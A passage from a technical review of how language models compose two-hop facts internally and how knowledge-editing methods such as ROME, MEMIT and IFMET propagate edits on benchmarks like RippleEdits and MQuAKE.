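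In the smallest model, both tests succeeded together for up to 46% of the prompts when the song changed. This is close to the 45% or so expected if the tests were unrelated, given their separate success rates of 71% and 64%. Yang and colleagues instead compare it with 25%, the rate for two coin flips. The 45% estimate is rough because the two success rates come from neighbouring layers, but it suggests that the model is not especially likely to recall the bridge entity on the prompts where recalling it helps.

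The results vary widely between types of prompt, which the averages don't show. Yang and colleagues counted the evidence for latent composition as strong if both tests succeeded together in more than 64% (0.8 × 0.8) of a type's prompts. The largest model passed this threshold for 12 of the 52 types, or 23%, when the researchers changed the first entity, and for 9 when they changed the relation. Countries made good bridge entities, as they did in SOCRATES. For prompts about the president of a country described by its anthem, stronger recall of the country made the predictions more consistent in 82% to 89% of cases, depending on the model.

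Even these types don't show that composition produces most of the answer. The second test records only the direction of the effect, so a tiny improvement counts as much as a large one. The predictions can also become more similar when both are wrong. Yang and colleagues were looking for any sign of a two-hop pathway, even one that another pathway outweighs, so a model that relies mostly on direct storage could pass.

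### Where the two hops happen

Biran and colleagues looked for both hops in six Llama and Pythia models, using a dataset of 82,020 two-hop questions. After filtering out shortcuts, they compared questions that a model answered correctly with questions it got wrong despite knowing both facts. To read the hidden states, they used *Patchscopes*, a method that makes the model describe one of its own states in words:

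1. Run the model on "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and save the hidden state at "Imagine", the last token of the first hop.
2. Give the model a second prompt that lists Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, each with a short description, and ends with a placeholder, "x".
3. Replace the hidden state of "x" with the saved one and let the model continue the text. If it writes about John Lennon, the saved state represents him.

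They inserted each saved state at every layer in turn and sampled three continuations each time. They counted a single mention of the bridge entity as a success. The table shows how often they found the entity at the end of the first hop, and the average layer where it first appeared.

| Model | Layers in model | Found, right answer | Found, wrong answer | First layer, right answer | First layer, wrong answer |
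|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56% | 41% | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 49% | 48% | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 46% | 46% | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 63% | 57% | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 75% | 78% | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73% | 61% | 5.0 | 6.3 |

A readable bridge entity is a poor predictor of whether the model will answer correctly. Biran and colleagues think timing matters more, because in four of the six models the bridge entity appeared later when the model failed. In the other two, it appeared slightly earlier.

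When the models answered correctly, the answer first appeared at the last token of the question. On average, it appeared between layers 13 and 17 in the five smaller models and around layer 31 in the largest, always in a later layer than the bridge entity. Small models trained from scratch show the same order.

Biran and colleagues also checked whether information passes from "Imagine" to the last token. They blocked attention between the two positions over seven layers at a time and looked for traces of Lennon at the last token. At least one of their methods detected important information passing in 78% to 97% of the correctly answered questions, mostly in the middle layers. But a direct route from the song to Ono would also have to carry information from "Imagine" to the last token, so blocking attention can't show which of the two routes the model used.

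If a model fails because it identifies Lennon too late to retrieve his spouse, processing his representation again should help. Biran and colleagues tested this with *back-patching*, in which they saved a hidden state from a later layer and reran the question with that state inserted at the same token in an earlier layer. When they patched at "Imagine", at least one pair of layers produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model. At the last token, the range was 36% to 62%.

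These models therefore had the facts they needed and could sometimes combine them when given more processing. The percentages probably overstate how often lateness caused the failures. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of layers, and a question counted as a success if any one of them worked, so some successes may be luck. But luck doesn't obviously explain why back-patching at the last token worked best when it moved states from the upper layers to the lower ones, which gives the model more layers in which to finish the computation. Biran and colleagues don't offer back-patching as a practical way to answer questions, since nobody knows in advance which pair of layers will work.

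### Swapping Texas for California

A more direct test is to replace the bridge entity with another and see whether the answer changes to match. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. In their prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the bridge entity is Texas, and Haiku completes the sentence with "Austin".

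Lindsey and colleagues first drew an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the steps that lead to one answer. They used a method from *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, which trains a *replacement model* to imitate the original model's MLP layers with *features*, units that respond to a narrow range of content. Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million features. The graph shows which features are active for a given prompt and how strongly each one raises or lowers the others. The researchers then label the features by looking at texts that activate them, and group related ones by hand.

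In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate others that promote naming a capital city. Together with the Texas features, these raise the probability of "Austin". The graph also contains a connection from the Dallas features to "Austin" that bypasses the Texas features.

Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in Haiku itself. Normally, Haiku gave "Austin" a probability of 98%. They suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku now answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 97%, although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. They repeated the swap with other places:

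| Texas replaced with | Haiku's answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| California | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | Victoria | 92% |
| China | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Constantinople | 93% |

This is much better evidence of composition than being able to read the bridge entity from the model's activations, because each time the state is changed, the answer becomes the new state's capital. Copying a whole hidden state from the Oakland prompt could also have copied information about Oakland. The researchers instead moved only selected features, and the ones they grouped as "Texas" weren't specific to any one city.

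The direct connection suggests that Haiku can also reach the answer by a shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that real two-step reasoning exists alongside this shortcut, so both can contribute to a single reply. If an edit made Haiku place Dallas in another state, the two-step reasoning should lead to that state's capital, while the shortcut would still make Austin more likely.

How strongly it would do so is unclear. Lindsey and colleagues don't report how much each route contributes to the 98%, and the swap doesn't measure this. They set the Texas features to minus twice their normal value, which may have actively suppressed "Austin" and masked any direct support from Dallas. Setting them to zero would be a gentler test. In another experiment, Haiku named other state capitals, such as Albany and Sacramento, when they suppressed the Dallas features, but that cuts off both routes at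 once.

The direct connection may also be a subject-object shortcut rather than a stored answer to this question. In that case, the Dallas features would raise the probability of "Austin" even if the prompt didn't ask for a capital. Or the connection might pass through a representation of Texas that the replacement model didn't capture. Whatever the features miss goes into "error nodes", which nobody can interpret.

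Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes in almost every prompt they examined. When they asked a model which sport Michael Jordan plays, for example, one route led from Jordan to basketball. A second route, which resembles a relation-object shortcut, led from the word "sport" to features that promote naming a sport in general, and this also raised the probability of "basketball".

Lindsey and colleagues chose these graphs from their successful examples, and they estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The replacement model also reuses the original model's attention patterns, so a graph can't show why the model attends to "Dallas".

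*ADAG* (2026) describes a similar experiment with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, in which software grouped and labelled the features. Steering many of the groups hardly changed the answer. When the researchers steered a group labelled "capital city first token", the model answered with the bridge entity, "Texas", instead of the capital, with a probability of 93%. When they steered the group labelled "Dallas Texas", "Austin" was still the most likely answer, at 53%. Because this group combines the first entity with the bridge entity, the result can't show whether the remaining support for "Austin" comes from a direct route or from the route through the bridge entity.

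### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

Most of these findings suggest that a model first identifies the bridge entity and then uses it to find the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, argue that this account fails for longer chains. They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with two to four hops that the models answered correctly. They looked for the first bridge entity at the name of the starting entity and for the answer at the end of the question. The table gives the average layer at which each first became readable in Llama 3. The last column counts only questions for which both became readable.

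| Hops | First bridge entity | Answer | Questions where the answer came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% |

Liu and colleagues call it a *layer-order inversion* when the answer becomes readable before the bridge entity. By their count, this happens in more than a third of individual two-hop questions. They write that they saw no inversion in two-hop questions, but that is true only of the averages.

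The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. In GPT-J, on average, the answer did not appear before the first bridge entity at any chain length. Patchscopes can also produce common names, such as those of countries, almost at random when it reads early layers. To reduce this noise, Liu and colleagues discarded the 90% of outputs least similar to the question. The four-hop inversion in Llama 3 remained, but the gap shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2 with the filter applied across the whole dataset, and to 0.8 with it applied to each question separately.

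In place of an orderly sequence, Liu and colleagues propose that the early MLP layers recall many related entities at once, including some that belong to later hops. Attention in the deeper layers then picks out the answer. They describe the probability of an answer as a sum over different routes. For the question $x$ about "Imagine", this would be

$$\begin{aligned} P(\text{Ono} \mid x) \approx{} & P(\pi_{\text{hop}} \mid x)\, P(\text{Lennon} \mid \text{Imagine, performer})\, P(\text{Ono} \mid \text{Lennon, spouse}) \\ & + P(\pi_{\text{direct}} \mid x)\, P(\text{Ono} \mid \pi_{\text{direct}}, x) + \dots \end{aligned}$$

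The first term is the route through Lennon, the second is direct recall of Ono, and the dots stand for all other routes. $P(\pi_{\text{hop}} \mid x)$ and $P(\pi_{\text{direct}} \mid x)$ are the weights of the two named routes. This account fits the two routes in the Dallas graph well, but it is more a description than a measurement, because Liu and colleagues don't estimate the weights.

They tested whether the early signs of an answer affect the model's output. They ran each question again with noise added to the starting entity, copied single activations from this noisy run into the normal one, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, changes to the early layers lowered it more at the last few tokens of the question than at the starting entity, especially for longer chains. In Llama 3, changes at the last tokens had much less effect than changes at the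 starting entity. The inversion was therefore clearest in Llama 3, where the early signal seemed to matter less. An answer can be readable early on and still go unused, as a readable bridge entity can.

For two-hop questions, the order that Biran and colleagues found still seems to be the usual one, though not the only one. Liu and colleagues suggest that back-patching works by making the answer easier to recall in the early layers, rather than by giving the model more time for the second hop. The success rates fit either explanation.

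They also found that the inputs to GPT-J's MLPs resembled each other much less across layers than within the same layer. Back-patching moves a state from a late layer to an early one, so it may give the early layer an input unlike any it normally receives, and the layer's response may not reflect how the model usually works. The same concern applies to some of the swaps in Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues had to activate the new features at eight times their original strength to replace Texas with British Columbia, China or the Byzantine Empire, compared with twice for California and Georgia.

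Liu and colleagues also found that models recall a fact differently in a multi-hop question than in a direct one. Even when a model knew every fact in a chain, entities from later hops were less often readable when it answered the question incorrectly. This could be a problem for ROME, which calculates its key from short texts about the subject. If a two-hop question produces a different key, the edited layer may not return the new object, even though the model gives it when asked directly. Liu and colleagues recommend that editors calculate keys from more than texts about the subject, and that researchers focus more on facts stored in attention layers, which most editing methods don't change.

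## Tests that change a premise and check its consequences

A more direct test is to edit one fact and check the model's answers about facts that follow from it. An answer should change if the model composes it from the edited premise and stay the same if the model stores it directly. This test doesn't require interpreting hidden states, and it also works for questions the model may have seen answered in training.

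The two best-known tests of this kind date from 2023. Both were designed to compare editing methods, not to study how models store derived facts, so what their results imply about storage is not obvious.

### RippleEdits

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, define the ripple effect of an edit as all the facts a model must add, change or delete to reflect the world after the edit. Their test set, RippleEdits, samples these facts within two hops of the edit, along with nearby facts that should stay the same. One of its edits adds an unrelated man, Nicholas Carminowe, to the siblings of the singer Prince. The table lists the six kinds of test item as questions.

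| Criterion | Question after the edit | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince, because the relation goes both ways |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe, because Prince founded the label |
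| Subject aliasing | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe, because this is Prince's full name |
| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, apart from Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same woman as before |

The compositionality criteria are closest to the "Imagine" example. The edited fact is the first hop in Compositionality I and the second hop in Compositionality II.

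The edits include 2,000 facts that had only recently appeared in Wikidata and 2,000 false ones, which replace a fact's object with another of the same type, such as making London the capital of France instead of Paris. Cohen and colleagues scored an edit only if the model gave the new object when asked directly. They also dropped questions that needed facts the model didn't know. For example, if an edit made Carminowe Prince's sibling, they would check that the model could name Carminowe's profession before asking for the profession of Prince's sibling. A wrong answer therefore can't be explained just by the model not knowing the other premise.

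They tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which trains a separate network to turn an ordinary fine-tuning update into a more targeted one. Average accuracy ranged from 38% to 66%. The models scored at least 86.8% on aliases in every setting, but this criterion tests little more than the edited fact itself. In GPT-2, ROME scored 37.9% on Compositionality I and 37.7% on Compositionality II, and MEMIT scored 35.3% and 39.1%, so accuracy hardly depended on which hop the edit changed. ROME scored only 37.6% on relation specificity, meaning it broke over 60% of the facts about the subject that the model had known and should have kept. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing any weights, gave the best results overall.

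Logical generalization was much harder for popular subjects. In GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on this criterion for random subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that edits to popular subjects affect more facts. Direct storage could also explain the difference, because texts about famous people state many derived facts outright. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

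### MQuAKE

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests chains of two to four facts. In its main example, an edit changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak. The answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should then change from Carrie Johnson to Sunak's wife, Akshata Murty.

They took chains about well-known entities from Wikidata and dropped any chain with an original fact that GPT-J couldn't recall. ChatGPT wrote three questions for each chain, and a model gets credit if it answers any of the three correctly. The larger part of the dataset contains 9,218 chains with between one and four false edits each, and the main experiments use a subset of 3,000. A further 1,868 chains use real changes between 2021 and 2023, such as the change of prime minister. With the false edits, GPT-J scored as follows:

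| Method | Edited facts recalled | Chains with every fact recalled | Multi-hop questions | Multi-hop questions with chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 100% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9% | 26.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 60.4% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

The drop in accuracy from 40.5% to about 7% seems to show that GPT-J had stored most of the multi-hop answers directly, and some of the drop probably does come from such shortcuts. Before the edit, the questions are about real facts, so the model could have memorized or guessed some of the answers. After the edit, the right answer follows from a chain that no training text contains, so accuracy would fall even if the edits were perfect.

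But the results with chain of thought show that the edits were imperfect. A model that writes out each step doesn't need to compose the facts latently, so a stored answer to the whole question should matter much less. After ROME's edits, GPT-J could recall every fact in 84.6% of the chains when asked about them one at a time. Yet it answered only 19.9% of the questions correctly with chain of thought, about half the rate of the unedited model. MEMIT did better than ROME on single facts and worse with chain of thought. So the edited models could often produce a new fact when asked for it directly but not use it in written reasoning. Zhong and colleagues responded with MeLLo, which keeps the edits outside the model's weights.

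### Propagation and disturbance in later studies

Later methods leave much the same problem. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, applied five of them to GPT-J, using edits from RippleEdits. They did not use RippleEdits' own questions. For each edit $e$, they built a set $C_c$ of facts that should change with it and a set $C_s$ of facts that should stay the same. They then measured two rates:

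$$\text{propagation}(e) = \frac{\text{facts in } C_c \text{ with the right new answer}}{|C_c|},$$

$$\text{disturbance}(e) = \frac{\text{facts in } C_s \text{ right before the edit and wrong after it}}{|C_s|}.$$

PMET is another locate-then-edit method. AlphaEdit restricts MEMIT's weight changes to protect existing facts, and GLAME uses a graph of related facts to plan the edit.

| Method | Desired propagation | Harmful disturbance |
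|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.47% | 65.92% |
| MEMIT | 58.17% | 65.85% |
| PMET | 58.93% | 66.28% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.83% | 71.19% |
| GLAME | 68.23% | 54.46% |
| Average | 62.53% | 64.74% |

On average, an edit therefore updated fewer than two-thirds of the facts it should have changed and disturbed nearly two-thirds of those it should have left alone. The disturbance rate may be too low, because a fact that the model got wrong before the edit counts as undisturbed. Huang and colleagues audited the facts chosen for 200 RippleEdits edits and judged the choice correct for about 95% of those that should change and 97% of those that should stay the same.

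The propagation figure looks better than the original RippleEdits scores, but the questions are different and so is the mix of consequences. A single average can also hide a complete failure on one kind of consequence. Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, report separate scores for 100 edits from the popular part of RippleEdits:

| Criterion | AlphaEdit | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 21.0% | 18.8% |
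| Compositionality I | 48.2% | 25.6% |
| Compositionality II | 0% | 0% |
| Subject aliasing | 100% | 13.1% |
| Preservation | 100% | 7.4% |
| Relation specificity | 59.7% | 22.0% |

AlphaEdit and MEMIT both edit early layers, so we would expect their zeros for Compositionality II if, as in the small models, the upper layers keep a separate copy of second-hop facts. But MEMIT scored 39.1% on the same criterion in the original tests on GPT-2, which doesn't fit this explanation. SUIT, the method the paper introduces, also scored exactly zero. The three zeros could mean that few suitable questions remained after filtering, or that something in the set-up prevented any success.

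The samples are small. The popular part has only about one preservation question for every two edits, so 100 edits yield about 50 before filtering. MEMIT's 13.1% on aliases is also odd, given that no method scored below 86.8% in the original tests. A model that can't answer a question about Prince under his full name has barely learned the edit, so its other scores are weak evidence of how derived facts are stored. A larger comparison would have to treat the two hops separately. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) sorts part of MQuAKE this way, with 240 questions that use the edited fact as the first hop and 359 as the second.

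### Answers that a model can copy

A model can also pass some of these tests without combining any facts. The sentence "Nicholas Carminowe is Prince's sibling" contains the right answers to the logical generalization, Compositionality II and subject aliasing questions about Prince. A model that has only become more likely to produce the names in that sentence could get all three right.

Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, found that the edit contained the answer to 31.9% of the propagation questions in their RippleEdits test set. If we count only the questions whose answers should follow the edit, the share is 46%, or 1,373 of 2,959. They then scored the two groups separately for a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters:

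| Method | Answer appears in the edit | Answer doesn't appear in the edit |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 11.6% | 9.2% |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 76.0% | 7.8% |
| MEND, standard version | 64.5% | 8.2% |
| MEMIT, standard version | 17.0% | 12.7% |

Fine-tuning and MEND greatly raised accuracy on the questions with copyable answers and slightly lowered it on the rest. Pooling the scores would make it look as if there had been substantial propagation.

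The scores in the last column are also low because Liu and colleagues kept questions even when the model didn't know the other facts involved, to give every method the same test. Many of these questions are about obscure people and places. Cohen and colleagues' filter avoids this problem but leaves each model with a different set of questions, which makes models hard to compare.

Zhong and colleagues chose MQuAKE's 3,000-chain subset so that edits for one chain would not conflict with the facts in another. This matters when an experimenter makes all the edits at once, because if one chain changes the prime minister and another relies on the old one, no model can get both right. In September 2024, they corrected the subset to resolve a conflict they had missed, and recommended that researchers use the new version. Such conflicts shouldn't affect the results in the table above, for which they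 edited one chain at a time, but they could affect older results for large batches of edits. Some later work, including *CaKE* (2025), reports results on both the original subset and a second version, and scores on the two are not interchangeable.

A model can also reach a correct final answer through incorrect steps. *PokeMQA* (2023) therefore adds a stricter measure to MQuAKE, giving credit only if every intermediate answer matches the expected chain. This measure works only for methods that make the model write out those answers, so it can't check latent composition.

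### Gradient similarity

Even with the same method and model, an edit can update some consequences of a fact and leave others unchanged. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for a property of the unedited model that predicts which consequences will be updated. They used each fact's *gradient*, a list of numbers that describes how a small change to each weight would affect the probability of the fact's answer. If two facts have similar gradients, a weight change that affects one should affect the other similarly.

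For an original fact with question $q_x$ and answer $a_x$, and a related fact with question $q_y$ and answer $a_y$, their measure is the cosine similarity of the two gradients:

$$\text{GradSim}(x, y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. They compared it with how well ROME and MEMIT edits spread to the consequences in RippleEdits, in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. The correlation reached 0.85. Huang and colleagues also found that facts with more similar gradients propagated better for most of the methods they tested.

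This is what we would expect if models compose some derived answers and store others directly. A composed answer depends on the weights that hold the premise, so the two gradients should overlap, while a directly stored answer can depend on other weights. In principle, an editor could use this overlap to estimate, before making an edit, which consequences are likely to change with the premise.

However, facts can also have similar gradients because their questions share words. One edit changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syria. The edited models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", and the gradients of the original and negated statements were very similar. When asked which language DiCaprio speaks, the models tended to answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic", and the edit's gradient was closer to the gradient for "Syria" than to the one for "Arabic". In a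 bilingual model, an edit in one language often failed to carry over to the other, and gradient similarity between the two languages was close to zero. These cases suggest that gradient similarity predicts where an edit will spread, even when that differs from where it should spread.

Similar gradients may not be enough to spread a change from one fact to another. If they were, facts that an edit should leave alone should be disturbed more often when their gradients are similar to the edited fact's. For such facts, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between gradient similarity and the change in the answer's probability, and Huang and colleagues found only a weak link between gradient similarity and disturbance. The data in Qin and colleagues' main experiment also fall into two clusters, which they attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits, and a gap between clusters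 can produce a high correlation by itself. They do not claim that gradient similarity causes propagation.

### What should follow from an edit

All these scores depend on a list of right answers, but the right answers after a false edit are often unclear. One MQuAKE item makes James Watt, the Scottish engineer, the creator of the film *WALL-E*, and moves the headquarters of the University of Glasgow to Beijing. The question is then which city the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters in. The expected answer is Beijing, because Watt worked for the University of Glasgow. But someone who learned that Watt had created *WALL-E* might sensibly conclude that he worked for Pixar, whose headquarters are in Emeryville. Emeryville was also the expected answer before the edit, so giving it would count as a failure to update.

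Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that editing a model is a form of *belief revision*, the problem of how to change the rest of one's beliefs after accepting a new one. Philosophers have worked on it for decades without finding a simple solution. The difficulty is that a new belief can contradict several old ones together without showing which of them to give up. For example, these three statements can't all be true if the performer has only one spouse:

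1. The performer of "Imagine" is Elvis Presley.
2. Elvis Presley's spouse is Priscilla Presley.
3. The spouse of the performer of "Imagine" is Yoko Ono.

An edit makes the model accept the first statement. The model can then become consistent by giving up the third statement, as editing tests require, or by giving up the second and concluding that Elvis married Ono. Logic alone doesn't determine which to give up. Editing tests assume that the other atomic facts stay fixed and that derived facts change, but a model that stores the third statement directly has no record that it is a derived fact.

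Many consequences of a changed premise are only probable. When Lionel Messi joined Inter Miami, he probably moved to the United States, but the transfer doesn't imply it. Hase and colleagues include labelling such consequences among twelve open problems with model editing. They also built a partly artificial dataset whose right answers come from an ideal reasoner that updates probabilities by Bayes' rule. This method determines what should follow from an edit, but only in a world simple enough for the calculation.

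The two benchmarks use more practical rules. Zhong and colleagues replace the edited object and look up the rest of the chain in Wikidata. Cohen and colleagues chose 54 relations and decided by hand which of them depend on which others, with a rule for working out each new answer. A fact about the subject should stay the same if its relation isn't listed as depending on the edited one.

Even careful rules about which facts an edit should change can conflict. Cohen and colleagues say that giving Prince a new sibling, Carminowe, shouldn't change who Prince's mother is. But they also give a rule that siblings have the same mother, which would require changing the mother of at least one of the two men. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect.

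True edits avoid much of this uncertainty because their consequences can be checked against real facts. After an edit that updates the UK prime minister to Rishi Sunak, a model should name Akshata Murty as the prime minister's wife. But newer models may have read about Sunak as prime minister during training, so they could have stored that answer directly instead of inferring it from the edit. False edits rule this out, though their consequences are less certain.

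### When the old answer survives

When a model fails a question after an edit, it often doesn't give the old answer. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 such failures after ROME edits in each of three models. The model gave the original answer in 27% of the failures for GPT-2, 24% for GPT-NeoX and 20.5% for Llama. In the rest, it declined to answer or gave a different wrong answer. If the model stored the derived fact directly, the old answer should survive the edit, so direct storage can't easily explain most of these failures. The percentages probably understate how often old answers survive among facts that should change, because the sample came from the whole test set, which also includes facts that should stay the same. For those facts, the original answer is correct and doesn't count as a failure.

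After an edit, a model might name Elvis Presley as the performer of "Imagine" but still give Yoko Ono as the performer's spouse. Direct storage would explain this result, but a model that stores no conclusions could also produce it if the edit missed a copy of the premise or didn't match a key. Asking the model to write out its reasoning would help separate these explanations. If it writes "John Lennon" as the intermediate step, the edit has failed to replace the premise. If it writes "Elvis Presley" and then "Priscilla Presley", the new premise is usable in writing and direct storage becomes more likely, though the immediate answer could still come from an unedited copy of the premise.

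## Editing methods that change where or how a fact is written

If an old answer survives because an edit missed a copy of the premise, changing that copy too should fix the problem. The small models trained from scratch kept such a copy in their upper layers and used it when the fact served as a second hop. In *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) looked for something similar in GPT-J, a pretrained model with 28 layers, and used what they found to build an editing method called IFMET.

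### Where GPT-J looks up the second fact

In one example, an edit changes the capital of Spain to Hartford. The edited model outputs "Hartford" when asked for the capital of Spain, but still outputs "Madrid" when asked for the capital of Pablo Picasso's country of citizenship.

For questions the unedited model could answer, the logit lens at the last token of two-hop prompts showed the bridge entity (here Spain) most clearly in layers 15 to 17 and the answer in layers 21 to 24. When the prompt named Spain directly, no such peak for Spain appeared before the answer.

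To test whether the answer depends on the bridge entity, they suppressed it. They took the scores that the logit lens gives for a hidden state $h_l$, lowered Spain's score to the lowest in the vocabulary, and called the result $s^*$. They then looked for the change $\Delta h$ that brings the hidden state closest to producing these scores:

$$\min_{\Delta h} \lVert W_U(h_l + \Delta h) - s^* \rVert^2.$$

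Making this change in layers 17 to 19 lowered the probability of the right answer, while suppressing an unrelated word had no significant effect. A similar test suggested that the model looks up the second fact in the MLPs in layers 17 to 21. That evidence is weaker because the paper describes changing an MLP's output and reading the answer from the same output, which can't show what the MLP did with its input. One caption refers to the input instead, which would make the test better.

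PMET, the editing method the study started from, changes only layers 3 to 8. If GPT-J retrieves second-hop facts in deeper layers, PMET's edits should work for first hops but fail for second hops. The table shows this result beside those of two later studies, *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (ROME) and *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (AlphaEdit). The three studies used different questions, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

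| Method | Model | Edited fact is the first hop | Edited fact is the second hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMET | GPT-J | 64.3% | 2.9% |
| ROME in layer 5 | GPT-J | 28.3% | 3.9% |
| AlphaEdit | Qwen2.5 7B | 58% | 9% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 30% | 6% |
| AlphaEdit | Qwen3 8B | 39% | 12% |

The gap is large in every row, although the original RippleEdits results for GPT-2 showed almost no gap. It also helps explain why AlphaEdit scored only 9.14 out of 100 on MQuAKE's multi-hop questions, and 9.75 with chain of thought, in the paper that introduced it, *AlphaEdit* (2024). Those scores were still higher than those of the other methods tested. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) reports success rates of about 99% or higher on single facts in three models, so failed edits don't explain the low scores.

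The gap may also arise because these methods compute their key from the subject's name, and the Picasso question never mentions Spain. The edited layer may therefore never receive the key that returns Hartford, whatever its depth.

### A second edit in deeper layers

IFMET changes both the depth and the key. For the Spanish example, it works like this:

1. Edit layers 3 to 8 with the direct prompt "The capital city of Spain is", taking the key from the last token of "Spain".
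2. Find a known fact that has Spain as its object, for instance that Barcelona is in Spain. The main version takes these facts from Wikidata and keeps those that pass a check of what the model can answer.
3. Write a two-hop prompt, "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is", and find the value vector that makes the model answer "Hartford".
4. Edit layers 16 to 20 to return that value, taking the key from the last token of the two-hop prompt.

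Both edits calculate the change to a weight matrix $W$ in the same way:

$$\Delta = R K_E^\top (C_0 + K_E K_E^\top)^{-1}, \qquad R = V_E - W K_E.$$

$K_E$ holds the keys for the edit, and $V_E$ holds the values that the layer should return for them. $R$ is the difference between those values and what the layer returns now. $C_0$ summarizes the keys of existing facts and limits how much the edit changes those facts.

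Without chain of thought, accuracy on the multi-hop questions from MQuAKE's 3,000 chains was 11.2% after editing with PMET and 23.0% after editing with IFMET. The paper's headline figure of 31.0% uses chain of thought. Most of the improvement came from questions with edits at the end of the chain, where accuracy rose from 6.5% to 33.4%.

The old answers to these questions are more relevant to how models store derived facts. GPT-J gave the old answer to 44.3% of the questions before any edit and 41.9% after PMET's edits, as we would expect if it stored the conclusions directly. After IFMET's edits, it gave the old answer to 24.3%. IFMET was given the new capital of Spain and a prompt about Barcelona, but no list of conclusions to correct. Many of the old answers that remained after PMET's edits therefore seem to have come from a premise that PMET had missed.

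Zhang and colleagues built their two-hop prompts partly from MQuAKE's own facts, and the paper doesn't mention excluding the first hop of the test question, so some edits may have trained the model on the question that later tested it. The two-hop prompts alone can't explain the gain, though. On a smaller set of questions, the full method, IFMET, scored 28.4%, compared with 15.9% for PMET. Using the two-hop prompts to edit shallow layers gave 15.1%, and using direct prompts to edit deep layers gave 17.7%. IFMET also disturbed more neighbouring facts, leaving 69.9% unchanged compared with PMET's 78.6%.

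*ACE* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) refines the choice of layers by scoring individual units in the MLPs. On a filtered part of MQuAKE, GPT-J scored 46.5% when edited with ACE and 37.0% with PMET. These scores also rely on chain of thought, so they don't show whether the edits improved latent composition. The paper also lists layers 28 to 30 among the important layers in GPT-J, but the model has no layers with those numbers.

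### The same fact in six layers

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing* takes a simpler approach and writes the same fact with ROME at several depths. ROME's update to a weight matrix is

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*},$$

where $k_*$ is the key for the edited subject, $v_*$ the new value, and $C = KK^\top$ a summary of the keys in a sample of ordinary text. For any key $k$, the layer's output changes by

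$$\hat{W}k - Wk = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*).$$

The fraction equals 1 when $k = k_*$ and usually shrinks as the keys become less alike. The edit therefore helps with a question only if the question produces a key similar to $k_*$.

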